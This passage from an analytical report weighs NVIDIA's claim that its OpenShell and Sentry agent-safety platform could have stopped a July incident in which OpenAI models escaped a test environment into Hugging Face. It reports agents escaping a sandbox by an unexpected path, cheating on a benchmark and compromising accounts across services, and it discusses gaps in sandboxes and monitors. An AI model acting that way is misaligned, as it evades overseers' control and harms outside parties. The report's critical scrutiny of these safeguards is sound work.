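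Each side has reasons for its position. The agencies write for operators of critical infrastructure, among others, and lose nothing when a company forgoes a useful agent. NVIDIA sells the chips that agents run on, and an agent that works around the clock uses more of them than one that drafts an occasional reply.

### The claim about Hugging Face

When NVIDIA released its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, linked it to the July incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nellis quotes him as saying that "From what we know", the platform "could have stopped the breach" if frontier labs had used it early on to evaluate models. Nellis's report opens with a stronger claim, that NVIDIA's tools "would have stopped" the hack.

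Boitano's condition means the platform would have had to be running at the laboratory, around the agents that escaped. Hugging Face couldn't have protected itself by installing OpenShell for its own agents. Likewise, a company that adopts the platform limits what its own agents can do to others, but it still needs ordinary defences against agents run by someone else.

The claim is plausible. OpenShell blocks connections to unlisted destinations, so an agent under test with no approved outside destination shouldn't be able to contact Hugging Face directly. If the agent escaped the sandbox anyway, Sentry might detect this from its separate chip and cut the agent off. But this depends on several conditions, most of which the public statements don't confirm.

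| What the claim requires | What the public statements establish |
|---|---|
| The laboratory used the platform for the test | Boitano states this as a condition |
| The policy didn't allow the route the agents took | No policy or route specified |
| The agents couldn't find a flaw in OpenShell itself | No published test with these agents |
| Sentry recognised the escape in time | NVIDIA says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but not that it has done so in a case like this |

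The second row matters most. According to NVIDIA's August article, the agents in this summer's incidents found, among other things, "an unexpected path" from laboratory environments to the open internet. Denying all other access doesn't close a path that runs through a service the laboratory deliberately approved. A different product may have its own unexpected paths. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports that the agent was trying to cheat on a benchmark and went on to compromise accounts across four services, so it was persistent as well as capable.

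NVIDIA's August article says a security claim should state the exact paths it covers, the assumptions behind it and what it leaves out, which is a good standard. Boitano's statement, as reported, meets part of it by naming where the platform had to be in use. Settling the rest would require reconstructing the test environment with the same models and the same reduced safeguards, and nobody appears to have published such a reconstruction.

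NVIDIA has interests in the claim beyond selling the platform. It paid $13 billion for Hugging Face some months after the incident, according to Nellis. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has rejected calls for broad AI safety regulation and treats escaped agents as an engineering problem, an argument that is more persuasive if NVIDIA has an engineering solution.

Even if a reconstruction confirmed the claim, it would provide little evidence about the false invoice, because a false payment to an approved supplier, unlike an escape from a test environment, doesn't cross a boundary that the platform is built to monitor.

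### Has anyone tested the designs independently?

In March, Ashley said the case for OpenShell lacked independent security audits and working deployments in regulated industries. There still appears to be no public independent audit of OpenShell, Sentry or the Secure Agent Workspace.

The closest thing to an outside assessment is the study by Pirch and colleagues, who attacked NemoClaw directly. Their results are consistent with the praise and criticism in Tucci's article. NemoClaw controlled files and connections well, but was much worse at controlling messages and keeping users' data separate.

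The study covers one package at one point in time, and its results may not carry over to NVIDIA's larger designs. For example, the workspace gives each user a separate virtual machine, which should stop one user from extracting another's data. The study also didn't test Sentry.

The software is also changing quickly. The blog post *NVIDIA's OpenShell*, by Brenner Axiom, points out that in March OpenShell's own introductory page described it as "Alpha software" for a single user, while NVIDIA's marketing made it sound ready for production. By the end of September, NVIDIA was calling it broadly available. The version released in early November was still numbered 0.1.7, and it changed the log format in a way that could break customers' monitoring. A result for one version may not hold for the next, so an audit would have to name the version and the policy it tested.

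The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges, but they conclude that the limits of existing tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents and their architectures reliably. Small changes in wording can change the results, and the tests capture only some of the conditions in a real company. These limits apply to any audit of NVIDIA's platform or its competitors' designs, whether the findings are favourable or not.
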